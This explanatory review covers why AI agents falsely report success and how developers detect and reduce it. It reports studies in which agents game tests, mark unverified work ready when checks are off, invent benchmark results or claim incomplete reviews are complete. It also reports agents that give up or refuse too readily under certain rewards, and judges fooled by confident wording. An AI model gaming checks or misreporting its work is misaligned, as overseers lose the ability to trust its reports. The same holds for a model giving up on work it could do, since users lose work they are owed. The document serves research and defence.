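| Stopping while a route remains | 403, and the shared folder is empty | 403, and the folder holds a current export |
| Giving a false reason | Empty value, with privacy wording in the prompt | All 200 rows, with the same privacy wording |

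The last pair would supply the comparison that Singh's experiment lacks. If the agent cites confidentiality in both versions, the wording has made it overcautious. If it cites confidentiality only when the value is empty, it is using the policy to explain a broken tool.

In the first pair, the grader should reject "the service has been shut down" in both versions, because even repeated 503s don't support that claim.

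## Why an agent may claim success it has not had

Suppose an agent says it has written a sales summary even though the data service refused it access. The agent may not have registered the refusal. Its instructions may have given it no acceptable way to report the refusal. Or its training may have rewarded claims of success whether or not they were true. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same run, but they lead to different predictions.

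If agents make false claims because they don't notice failures, they should make fewer when failures are easier to see, and their reasoning should show no sign of the failures. If instructions are the cause, false claims should drop when a developer adds a way to report failure, even if the failure was already obvious. If training is the cause, some false claims should remain when the failure is obvious and the agent is free to report it, and changing the reward in training should change how many remain.

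### When a false claim pays

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The calculation below uses invented values to show when this would teach an agent to make false claims.

Suppose the agent has failed. The grader gives 1 for a claim of success that it accepts and h for an honest failure report, and deducts λ for a false claim that it catches. It accepts a false claim with chance s. A false claim then earns s − (1 − s)λ on average, which is more than h when

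s > (h + λ) / (1 + λ)

| Honest report earns (h) | Caught false claim costs (λ) | A false claim pays if its chance of acceptance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 9 | 0.9 |

If honesty earns no reward and a false claim carries no penalty, an agent has an expected gain from falsely claiming success whenever there is any chance the grader will accept the claim. A penalty equal to the reward for an accepted claim removes that gain only if the grader catches at least half of the false claims. If the grader accepts 90% of them, the penalty has to be at least nine times the reward.

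Paying for honest failure reports has a cost too. Suppose trying the task costs e, the attempt succeeds with chance p, and the agent reports truthfully either way. Trying earns p + (1 − p)h − e on average. Giving up at once and saying so earns h. Trying therefore pays only when

p(1 − h) > e

If e is 0.1 and honest failure earns nothing, the agent should try any task with more than a 10% chance of success. If honest failure earns 0.5, the chance has to be above 20%, and if it earns 0.8, above 50%. A larger h therefore makes the agent give up more often. A grader could award h only when the task was impossible, but it would have to identify the impossible tasks.

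Researchers have seen a similar effect in question answering. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. After this training, the open model Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, but its overall accuracy fell slightly. In the formula, this reward sets h to 1, so the model should have answered only when it was certain. It still gave many wrong answers, so training evidently didn't make it as cautious as the reward allowed. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

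### What benchmarks give credit for

Many benchmarks resemble the first row of the table, with h and λ both at zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason models keep making things up. Under binary grading, a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Whatever the model believes, some answer has a chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use binary grading, including SWE-bench, where a proposed software fix either passes the tests or doesn't.

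A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues think that a few extra honesty tests won't outweigh this, and that the main benchmarks have to change. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With that penalty as λ and h at zero, the formula above gives a threshold of exactly t. A 90% threshold needs a penalty of 9, as in the last row. (For a 75% threshold the penalty should be 3, although the paper prints 2.)

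The argument fits less well when an agent knows it has failed. A guess about somebody's birthday may be correct, but the claim "I have written the summary" is false if a 403 error stopped the agent from writing it, so it earns credit only if the grader makes a mistake. SWE-bench grades the code by running tests and doesn't use the agent's final message, so "I couldn't fix this" and "All fixed" both score 0 if the code is wrong. A false message helps the agent only where a person or another model reads it and believes it.

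Binary grading more easily explains why an agent might submit an untested fix and call it finished, because the fix could work. Even then, the argument assumes that developers train their models to score well on benchmarks. That is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues support it with mathematics and a survey of benchmarks, not a training experiment.

Graders can also accept work that they would reject if they checked how the agent did it. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined runs on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark related to the one Advani used. They call a run a "corrupt success" if it reached the right final state but failed to meet at least one of six requirements. The agent had to follow company policy, describe that policy correctly, report data accurately, claim only actions it had taken, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's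 questions. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Agent | Domain | Scored as success | Success without a violation | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
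| Mistral Large 3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In the retail tasks, Mistral beat Kimi on the ordinary score but did worse once violations counted. A developer who chose between them by the ordinary score would pick Mistral, which broke the rules more often, and training on that score could reinforce rule-breaking.

False claims of success were a minority of the violations, however. In the airline runs that Cao and colleagues checked by hand, claims that didn't match the agent's actions made up 18.9% of GPT-5's errors, 14.7% of Mistral's and 2.2% of Kimi's. GPT-5 would typically tell the customer it was going to do something, get confirmation and then never make the tool call. The benchmark may have caused some of these cases, because its simulated customer occasionally ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed the action. The study also measured finished models, so although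 a reward could reinforce this behaviour, the study doesn't show that one did.

### Experiments that change the reward

To find out whether a reward causes false reports, researchers have to train models under different rewards and compare them. Bottman and Oblomkov did this in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), using models of up to about 4 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to say whether a Python function was correct. If it answered "buggy", it had to supply an input that made the function fail, which a program could check. If it answered "correct", it received a reward b without any check.

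When the function is buggy, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. The honest answer earns r only if the model's example works, which happens with probability p. The training method samples eight answers to each question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. In a group with both kinds of answer, it therefore favours the bluff when b is greater than p × r.

The results mostly followed this comparison. Across code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run that started with p × r above b ended in collapse, defined as a rate of honest answers of 20% or less. Most runs that started with p × r well below b did collapse.

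Whether models stayed honest depended on how honesty was rewarded, as well as on the average reward at the start. Bottman and Oblomkov also trained models with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at the same initial average rate as the checker. In nine matched pairs of runs that started below the break-even point, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the nine checked runs stayed honest or recovered. The checker rewarded only valid evidence, so the models got better at producing it, and honesty sometimes became worthwhile before it had disappeared.

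Before training, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish logic puzzles whose goal could be derived from those whose goal couldn't. In ten collapsed models, the probe still ranked a random pair of puzzles, one of each kind, correctly 92% to 99% of the time, so the models had kept the information they needed for an honest answer. But with its original cut-off, the probe now classed 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, as the models' answers did. It is therefore safer to say that the models' internal activity still reflected the distinction than that the models knew the truth and hid it.

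Rewarding the honest verdict too much caused the opposite error. When the reward for answering "buggy" was three times the break-even amount, two code models ended up accepting only 45% and 52% of correct functions, down from 80% and 74%. In the mathematics task, a correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost points. The starting model was right about 70% of the time. It kept answering when the penalty was about 3, but at about 9 it almost stopped answering, even on problems it could have solved.

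This is good evidence that a flawed reward can lead a previously honest model to produce false reports. But the models gave a single verdict on each problem and used no tools. The researchers also built the flaw into the reward deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often commercial training contains such a flaw.

### Claims of a complete review

The evidence about commercial training is more indirect. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributes false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI knows how it trained o3, so its explanation deserves some weight, but it isn't independent evidence.

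In their own experiment, Smyth and colleagues tested agents on a task in which nothing was broken. They asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to describe how they had scoped the review. The files fitted within every model's context window, but agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Agents explicitly claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in only 19.6%.

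The prompt asked about scope, so the agents' claims of a complete review are unlikely to come from having no way to report the gap. Losing count doesn't explain them well either, because agents that had read less than a tenth of the material made the claim about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, and a larger gap should be easier to notice. But the published analysis compares reports with tool calls, not with the agents' reasoning, so it can't establish what an agent had noticed.

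Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could lead agents to claim success they haven't had. Graders may have been unable to tell finished work from a convincing report, and so rewarded both. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, and they never learned whether the work or the report mattered. Better graders would address the first problem, but the second would also require harder tasks on which agents sometimes fail. The researchers say their experiment doesn't test whether training pressure is the cause.

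They also report that OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. The training may still have had an effect, since nobody tested the same models without it, and an unfinished review is quite different from an impossible task.

### Testing motives by changing the situation

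A 2026 study examined why models engage in "task gaming", which it defines as actions that appear to complete a task but don't, such as writing code to fit particular tests or falsely claiming to have finished. The researchers changed one feature of a situation and reran the agent, often from partway through an earlier run. Most of the experiments used DeepSeek V4 Pro. Others used Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.7 Code and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, and some comparisons covered 20 models.

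In the most realistic task, the agent had to make a chart load in under 150 milliseconds without changing its appearance, and mark the work as ready only if it succeeded. The automatic test for both requirements was switched off. In one run, V4 Pro produced a fast chart that looked wrong, noted that the active checks wouldn't catch it, and marked it as ready. The researchers restarted this run many times from just before that decision. When they inserted a notice that the test was back on, V4 Pro stopped gaming the task. A notice that the test was still off made little difference, so a reminder of the test doesn't by itself explain the change.

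In this run, the agent made the false claim because it expected no check. This behaviour was rare, occurring in 2 of 77 ordinary runs, and the researchers claim only that the mechanism exists.

Another run of the same task suggests a different mechanism. The speed measurements were unreliable because the computer was overloaded, and none was below 150 milliseconds. V4 Pro added up some favourable estimates, concluded that the chart would be fast enough on a normal machine and marked it as ready. Switching the test back on didn't deter it. It marked the work as ready in 73 of 96 reruns without the notice and 55 of 57 with it. An agent trying to hide a failure should have become more cautious. V4 Pro seems to have persuaded itself that it had succeeded, which is closer to overlooking a failure than to hiding one, although it had the measurements.

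The researchers also tested all-or-nothing scoring, using a programming task with one wrong test. V4 Pro could read the script that calculated its score. It was more than ten times as likely to write code to fit the wrong test when a single failure reduced the score to zero as when it got credit for the tests it passed. This resembles the effect of raising h, but the score was part of the task, so the experiment shows how the trained model responds to incentives, not what its training rewarded. Letting the agent ask the user a question in the same task cut the behaviour from 12.2% to 0.4%, so the lack of an acceptable alternative was evidently a large part of the cause of this kind of gaming.

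GPT-OSS-120B provided the clearest cases of a model noticing a problem without reporting it. In one task, it had to add a check that blocks code with errors to a project that already contained 258 errors. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the work was complete and correct. The model acknowledged in its reasoning that it wasn't in 92% of cases, but told the user so in only 33%. It also cheated less as the inspection described in the prompt became more thorough.

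Written reasoning is not always this informative. When the researchers reran the last step of the overloaded chart task, V4 Pro invented benchmark results in 38 of 100 descriptions of its work, without planning to do so in its reasoning. They suspect that training against automated graders made this a habit, but they didn't test that. Stated motives can also mislead. V4 Pro sometimes wrote sentences such as "Wait, I just want to pass" before cheating. When the researchers had it write something else at those points, its cheating rate fell by only about 5 percentage points, which could be chance.

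The study concludes that task gaming is neither a crude fixed habit nor simply a misguided attempt to follow instructions. Some of the evidence for the second conclusion comes from runs in which models kept working after being notified that nobody needed the result. The researchers interpret this as an intrinsic interest in finishing, but a tendency to finish tasks, reinforced by rewards in training, would look much the same.

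Across the 20 models, those that invented instructions for a fictional program tended to cheat more on the programming task with the wrong test. This correlation could reflect a general tendency to bluff, but it could also reflect developers' priorities, since a company that works on one problem probably works on the other. The models at the extremes accounted for most of it, and other pairs of tests were more weakly correlated.

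### How far each explanation goes

An experiment by Kaynar and colleagues directly supports the explanation that agents don't notice the failure. Their agents fabricated less than half as often when they received a plain denial instead of misleading partial data. Not noticing probably explains many false reports after silent failures. It can't explain the cases where GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the problem in its reasoning but left it out of its reply.

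Experiments also show that whether agents report failure honestly depends partly on the responses available to them. Guo and colleagues gave agents a tool for reporting failure, which helped a lot when the file readers were broken but very little when there was no download tool, so a way to report failure isn't always enough. Framework prompts that require a final answer may add to the problem, but they don't fully explain it, because an agent could break the required format to say that it had failed. Its preference for a false answer in the right format probably comes from training.

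The evidence that training causes agents to claim false success is weaker than the popularity of that explanation suggests. The controlled evidence comes from small models trained with deliberately flawed rewards. For large commercial agents, the evidence is mainly OpenAI's account of o3 and the differences between models. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested differed widely in how often they deceived under the same pressures. Different training could explain that range, but the models also differ in size and ability, so this is a correlation too. The experiments with oversight and partial credit do show causation, but only for how a finished model behaves in a given situation. A model that cuts corners when unsupervised could have learned to do so from human writing instead of from a reward.

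Training could also cause an agent to miss its own failures. If an honest failure report earns no reward, an agent benefits from checking its work only when it can fix the problems it finds. Otherwise, checking takes effort and can only lead the agent to replace a claim that might be accepted with an admission that earns nothing. An agent trained this way might sincerely believe its report because it never learned to check. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a capable agent with rewards that differ only in how they treat the final report, then measuring how often each copy checks its work and how often it reports the failures it finds. None of the studies described here did that.

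## How to get and check truthful failure reports

Most developers can't retrain the model they use, but they can change what its tools return, what its instructions say and how much they trust its final report. The tools are a good place to start, because a check there can reveal a fault that the model couldn't otherwise detect.

### Declaring the fault before the model reads the result

Sethi and colleagues found far less dishonesty when the tool declared its failure, so they suggest turning silent failures into declared ones at the tool boundary, after the harness receives a response but before the model sees it. They leave this for future work, so their study doesn't show how well it would work.

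A harness could use three kinds of check. A schema check compares the response with a description of its expected contents, such as a numeric revenue field. A freshness check compares the date of the data with the oldest date the task allows. A completeness check compares the number of records with the number expected. Each check can also reject good data, as these examples from the sales task show.

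| What the data service returns | Check that catches it | When the same check rejects good data |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" instead of a revenue figure | Schema | The service has started writing numbers as text |
| Figures last updated two months ago | Freshness | The figures are final and nobody needs to update them |
| 100 well-formed rows | Completeness | Half of the shops have closed |
| An empty list | Completeness | There were no sales to list |

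The completeness check is the hardest to write, because the expected number of rows has to come from somewhere other than the rows. A tool can supply it. For example, Song and colleagues changed the medical records tool to return the total number of records.

Kaynar and colleagues came closest to testing this remedy when they replaced misleading partial data with a plain denial, which more than halved fabrication. A real check would probably achieve less, because the researchers already knew which responses were bad, while a harness has to detect them.

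The harness designer must also decide whether to withhold the incomplete data from the agent. If the harness passes on the 100 rows with the note "100 of 200 rows returned", the agent can still give an honest subtotal, but it could also use the rows to report a false total. None of these studies compared the two options.

### Giving the model a way to report failure

Sethi and colleagues tested changes to the prompt. The most effective was an instruction to start the reply with a single line, either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". The prompt says to choose FAILED whenever the tool didn't return a usable value, and gives examples such as empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text.

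This reduced dishonest replies from 14.10% to 0.87% (6 of 688). Ninety-two replies improved and one got worse. The researchers chose the prompt from five candidates using half of the subject areas and confirmed it on the other half, so a lucky choice is unlikely to explain the result.

Two other prompts told the model to verify the tool's value but gave it no status to declare. Dishonest replies fell to 6.54% when this instruction was added to the prompt, and to 4.51% when it replaced the original instruction to rely on the tool. Sethi and colleagues conclude that naming a failure state is what matters. That may well be right, but the most effective prompt also describes most of the faults in the test. A model that has just read about redacted placeholders should recognise "[REDACTED]" more easily, so some of the gain may come from noticing more faults.

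The line also helped when the researchers added it to the prompts of three agent frameworks, though less.

| Framework prompt | Dishonest replies, without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI (half of the subject areas) | 28.29% | 6.09% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.41% | 3.56% |
| smolagents | 12.06% | 5.81% |

A harness can easily search for the status line and use it as a warning signal. Between 45.8% and 49.1% of replies that left out the line contained fabrications. When the model declared FAILED, the judge independently rated more than 99.6% of the replies as honest, but a few replies had a correct FAILED line and then gave a false reason for the failure.

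But every tool in this test failed, so a model that always printed FAILED would have had a perfect score. The false alarm rate on working tools is unknown, and the line's usefulness could easily depend on it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 calls return unusable values, and the model flags all 20 but also wrongly flags 3% of the other 980. It would print FAILED about 49 times, including about 29 false alarms.

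In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu and colleagues tested a longer format with four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. After a 403 in the sales example, the agent would have to state that the summary isn't done, that the service refused the request, that it has no figures for the quarter, and that somebody needs to grant it access. They compared this format with a plain instruction to make no unsupported claims and to disclose the limitation. The table shows how often each model falsely claimed success.

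| Model | Four fields | Plain instruction | No special instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 3 | 2.0% | 20.5% | 26.5% |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 0.0% | 19.5% | 29.5% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 0.5% | 6.5% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.0% | 5.5% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 3.0% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 0.5% | 6.0% |
| All six | 0.8% | 9.3% | 22.8% |

The plain instruction worked well for Sonnet but did little for Nemotron, whereas the four fields worked for every model. The fields also reduced the share of replies with fabricated details from 28.3% to 0.8%. They raised the share of useful replies from 74.9% to 98.8%, so the models weren't avoiding false claims by refusing to help.

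This benchmark has the same gap as the status line test. None of its tasks had a working tool, so nobody knows whether the four fields would make a model deny or play down work it had done. The format's wording, rules and layout also changed together, so the results don't show which of them helped. Many of the model's original false claims were also responses to users who demanded a bare "pass" or "fail", which left no room for a truthful answer. The four fields allow one, so part of the gain may come from the developer's format overriding the user's.

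General instructions to be honest have had weaker effects. Kaynar and colleagues added a short clause telling agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, and the share of correct answers hardly changed. In tests by Guo and colleagues, agents explicitly told to report problems still misreported between a quarter and a half of the time.

A named option such as FAILED probably works better because it resolves a conflict between instructions. A prompt containing "answer from the tool's value" and "be honest" doesn't specify what a finished reply looks like when there is no value. Guo and colleagues point out that a tool error is often just a line of text among many, with no instruction about what to do next. A status field supplies that instruction. It also requires the model to state whether the task failed before it writes the answer.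 If the model has already written FAILED, giving a balance would contradict that status. Without a status field, the model can leave the failure out without writing anything false about it.

Neither approach helps much when the agent hasn't noticed the fault. The honesty clause reduced fabrication from 15% to 6% after permission denials and from 13% to 7% when a login was required, but with partial data, the rate was 38% without the clause and 40% with it. An agent that hasn't noticed missing rows will write "OK". The evidence field might help the reader, since "100 rows from the data service" would alert anyone who knows there are 200 shops. The benchmark contained only visible failures, so it doesn't test this.

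### A monitor that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues also built a Monitor, which combines ordinary code with a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. This model is stronger than any of the four agents it supervised.

After the first error in a run, the Monitor reviews each further step. Code counts identical retries and consecutive errors, and the model checks for known problems, such as repeating a call that cannot succeed or giving up after one error. The Monitor can then send the agent a correction, up to five times per run.

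When the agent submits its final answer, the Monitor applies up to four checks.

1. Code extracts the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tools' outputs. If none of them appears there, the Monitor rejects the answer.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, the Monitor asks the agent to restate its result and checks that.
3. If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before the first check can reject anything, because a correct total needn't appear in any tool's output.
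4. The model then reads any answer that the code hasn't settled, and decides only whether it addresses the question the user asked.

When an answer is rejected, the agent receives a correction and can revise the answer once. The researchers gave most of the checking to code because an earlier version, which only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, often rejected correct answers. Of that version's 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

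The table compares the Monitor with the honesty clause. The honest failure rate for the clause is calculated from the other two figures.

| | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated, partial data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 38.3% |
| Honesty clause | 44.9% | 13.7% | 41.4% | 40% |
| Monitor without the fourth check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% | 40.7% |
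| Full Monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% | 32.1% |

Without its fourth check, the Monitor reduced fabrication by about as much as the one-sentence honesty clause. The Monitor's main advantage was that agents completed more tasks, while the clause mostly replaced false answers with admissions of failure. Some of that advantage may come from a stronger model advising the agent during the run. Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent closest to the Monitor in ability, fabricated less often with the Monitor, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 percentage points. The Monitor also adds an average of 6.4 model calls to a run in which the agent takes about 11 steps.

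Most of these checks failed to catch partial data. The step reviews begin only after an error, and partial data doesn't produce one, so the Monitor never intervened in 224 of 324 such runs. The final checks didn't help much because they compare the answer with what the tools returned. If an agent adds up 100 of the 200 rows, code that adds up the same 100 rows will get the same total.

The first check can also pass a report with one real figure and one invented figure, because it rejects an answer only if none of the main values appears in a tool's output.

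### Asking another model whether the task succeeded

Many developers use the simpler method of having a model read the record of a run and judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five such judges on the customer-service runs from tau2-bench and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

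The highest score from any judge was 0.640, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's last message. Checklists and step-by-step instructions didn't help much, and Sonnet scored only 0.632 even with the full task specification. The other judges were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. All five models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

The judges seem to have relied on what the agents said. They rated runs as more complete when the agent used confident wording such as "successfully", whether or not it had completed the task. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30, because the judges tended to rate agents that admitted failure lower than those that falsely claimed success. Training an agent against judges like these would reward it for confident false claims.

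Advani then trained much simpler detectors on runs with known outcomes. They count words and pairs of words, giving more weight to those that are rare in other runs, and learn which ones tend to accompany false success. On tasks outside the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. On the AppWorld runs, where they used the sequence of tool calls instead of words, they reached 0.95. The clearest sign of false success there was a series of repeated lookups with no changes.

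However, the word detectors transfer poorly between domains. A detector trained on the airline runs and tested on the retail runs, or the reverse, scored 0.66 to 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain, a simple detector scored 0.79 to 0.83, so a developer needs to check and label a modest number of runs before using one.

About 7% of the runs in this comparison were false successes. In 1,000 runs, a reviewer who read the 100 that the detector ranked as most suspicious would find about 50 of the 70 false successes, and the other 50 runs would be false alarms. The detector is useful for choosing which runs a person should check, but not for rejecting work automatically.

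Advani reports that the best judge would find only 13% of false successes at the same level of review, compared with the detector's 72%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the published precision figures imply that about 45% of the runs in its test sample were false successes. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the sample would find only about 22% of them. The detectors still score clearly higher on AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

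A detector that relies on wording is also easy to fool. In a small test, Advani rewrote the last messages of honest failures in a confident style, which changed the verdicts of both detectors and judges in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

### Checking the result directly

For work where mistakes have serious consequences, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claims with the state of the system. In the sales example, the harness would open the shared folder, confirm that the agent saved a summary during this run, count the shops it covers and compare its total with an independent figure. Like looking up a payment before repeating it, this relies on the state of the system rather than the wording of the agent's final message.

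The figure has to be independent because a second query to a faulty service may return the same 100 rows. Each kind of task also needs its own check, which is easy to write for a booking or a payment and hard for a written analysis. A folder check can confirm that a summary exists and has the right total, but not that its explanation of falling sales is sound.

Reports of failure need checking as well. A harness can compare the agent's stated reason with the errors in its log, so it could reject "the service has been shut down" when the log contains only one 503 error. It can't prove that no other approach would have worked, but it can list the ones the agent tried. It could also attach any unresolved errors to the final report, so that the user sees a 403 error even if the model doesn't mention it.

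### Rewarding a separate confession

Companies that train models can also reward honest failure reports, but a model may then learn to give up, because a single reward covers both the report and the attempt. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that avoids this problem.

The model first answers as usual, then receives a message requesting a "confession". In it, the model lists what its answer should have achieved, says whether the answer achieved it and names any uncertainties. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and this reward never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it. Because the two rewards are separate, a model gains nothing by abandoning a difficult task early.

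OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage is out of all cases, including those where the model had nothing to confess. If it had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

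Confessions also need a grader, and a model could learn to fool it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the confession reward. A model with a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the task's grader has a higher expected reward if it cheats. But even if the confession grader would accept a false denial half the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than denying as long as the grader accepts true confessions more than half the time. True confessions are easy to verify because the model can point to the exact place where it cheated.

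In one experiment that supports this, the model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and a grader that counted badly scored both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to trick the grader by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. Its confessions still became more accurate during training, and by the end it admitted nearly all of these failures.

The same reasoning could lead a model to stay silent about a fault that is hard to explain. Suppose the grader notices a missing confession 2% of the time but misunderstands a true one 10% of the time. The model would then score higher by leaving out the serious fault and admitting something trivial. This problem is unlikely with tool failures that produced an error, since the model can easily point to a 403 in the log.

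Confessions share the main limit of the other remedies, because a model can't confess to a fault it hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't recognised. A confession also doesn't correct the answer, so the agent could still tell the user that the summary is ready. The user would learn the truth only if the harness asked for the confession and acted on it.

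In a later training run, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to admit a specific failure instead of saying it was unsure. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, which involved deliberately doing badly. The model often admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a consequence of scoring well, much like an agent that reports a failure but leaves out the true reason.

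*Split Personality Training* (2026) objects that confession training changes the same weights the model uses for its ordinary work, so it could in theory make that work worse. The paper instead puts honest reporting in a small add-on that is active only during the review. OpenAI's account doesn't settle whether confession training has this effect.

A model may also confess to things it hasn't done, so developers shouldn't treat a confession as proof. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four traits it hadn't been trained to have, including inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. Some of these admissions could be true, since an ordinary model may invent citations at times. None of the models had OpenAI's training.

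OpenAI calls its work a proof of concept, and Barak and colleagues say they plan to train at a larger scale. Neither account describes confessions in a released product.

### Training on tasks that can't be done

A company can also train a model on impossible tasks and reward it for reporting failure, as OpenAI did after o3's false claims. It is hard to do this without making the model give up on tasks it could finish.

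In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to teach models both to solve tasks and to fall back when an attempt would be unreliable. They focus on tasks where a failed attempt can do damage, such as corrupting a database. They report that the models mostly kept their ability to solve tasks and used the fallback selectively. This training addresses an agent's actions more than its reports, because an agent that sensibly leaves the database alone still has to tell the user why.

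Later training may undo a model's habit of admitting failure. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) tests this mainly on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The researchers first trained small models on correct solutions and on examples that begin with a real search in which the model couldn't reach the target, then report the failure and stop. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded success and gave no direct reward for admitting failure. The paper concludes, in its subtitle, that failure disclosure is "unstable under reinforcement learning".

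This fits the calculation for a grader that gives no credit for an honest failure report, although small models playing a number game differ greatly from commercial agents. One response is to keep rewarding honesty throughout training. Barak and colleagues think confessions suit this because the confession grader doesn't need to know the right answer, so it could work on any training task. A developer who trains an honest model further for task success should at least repeat the honesty tests afterwards and include solvable tasks in them.
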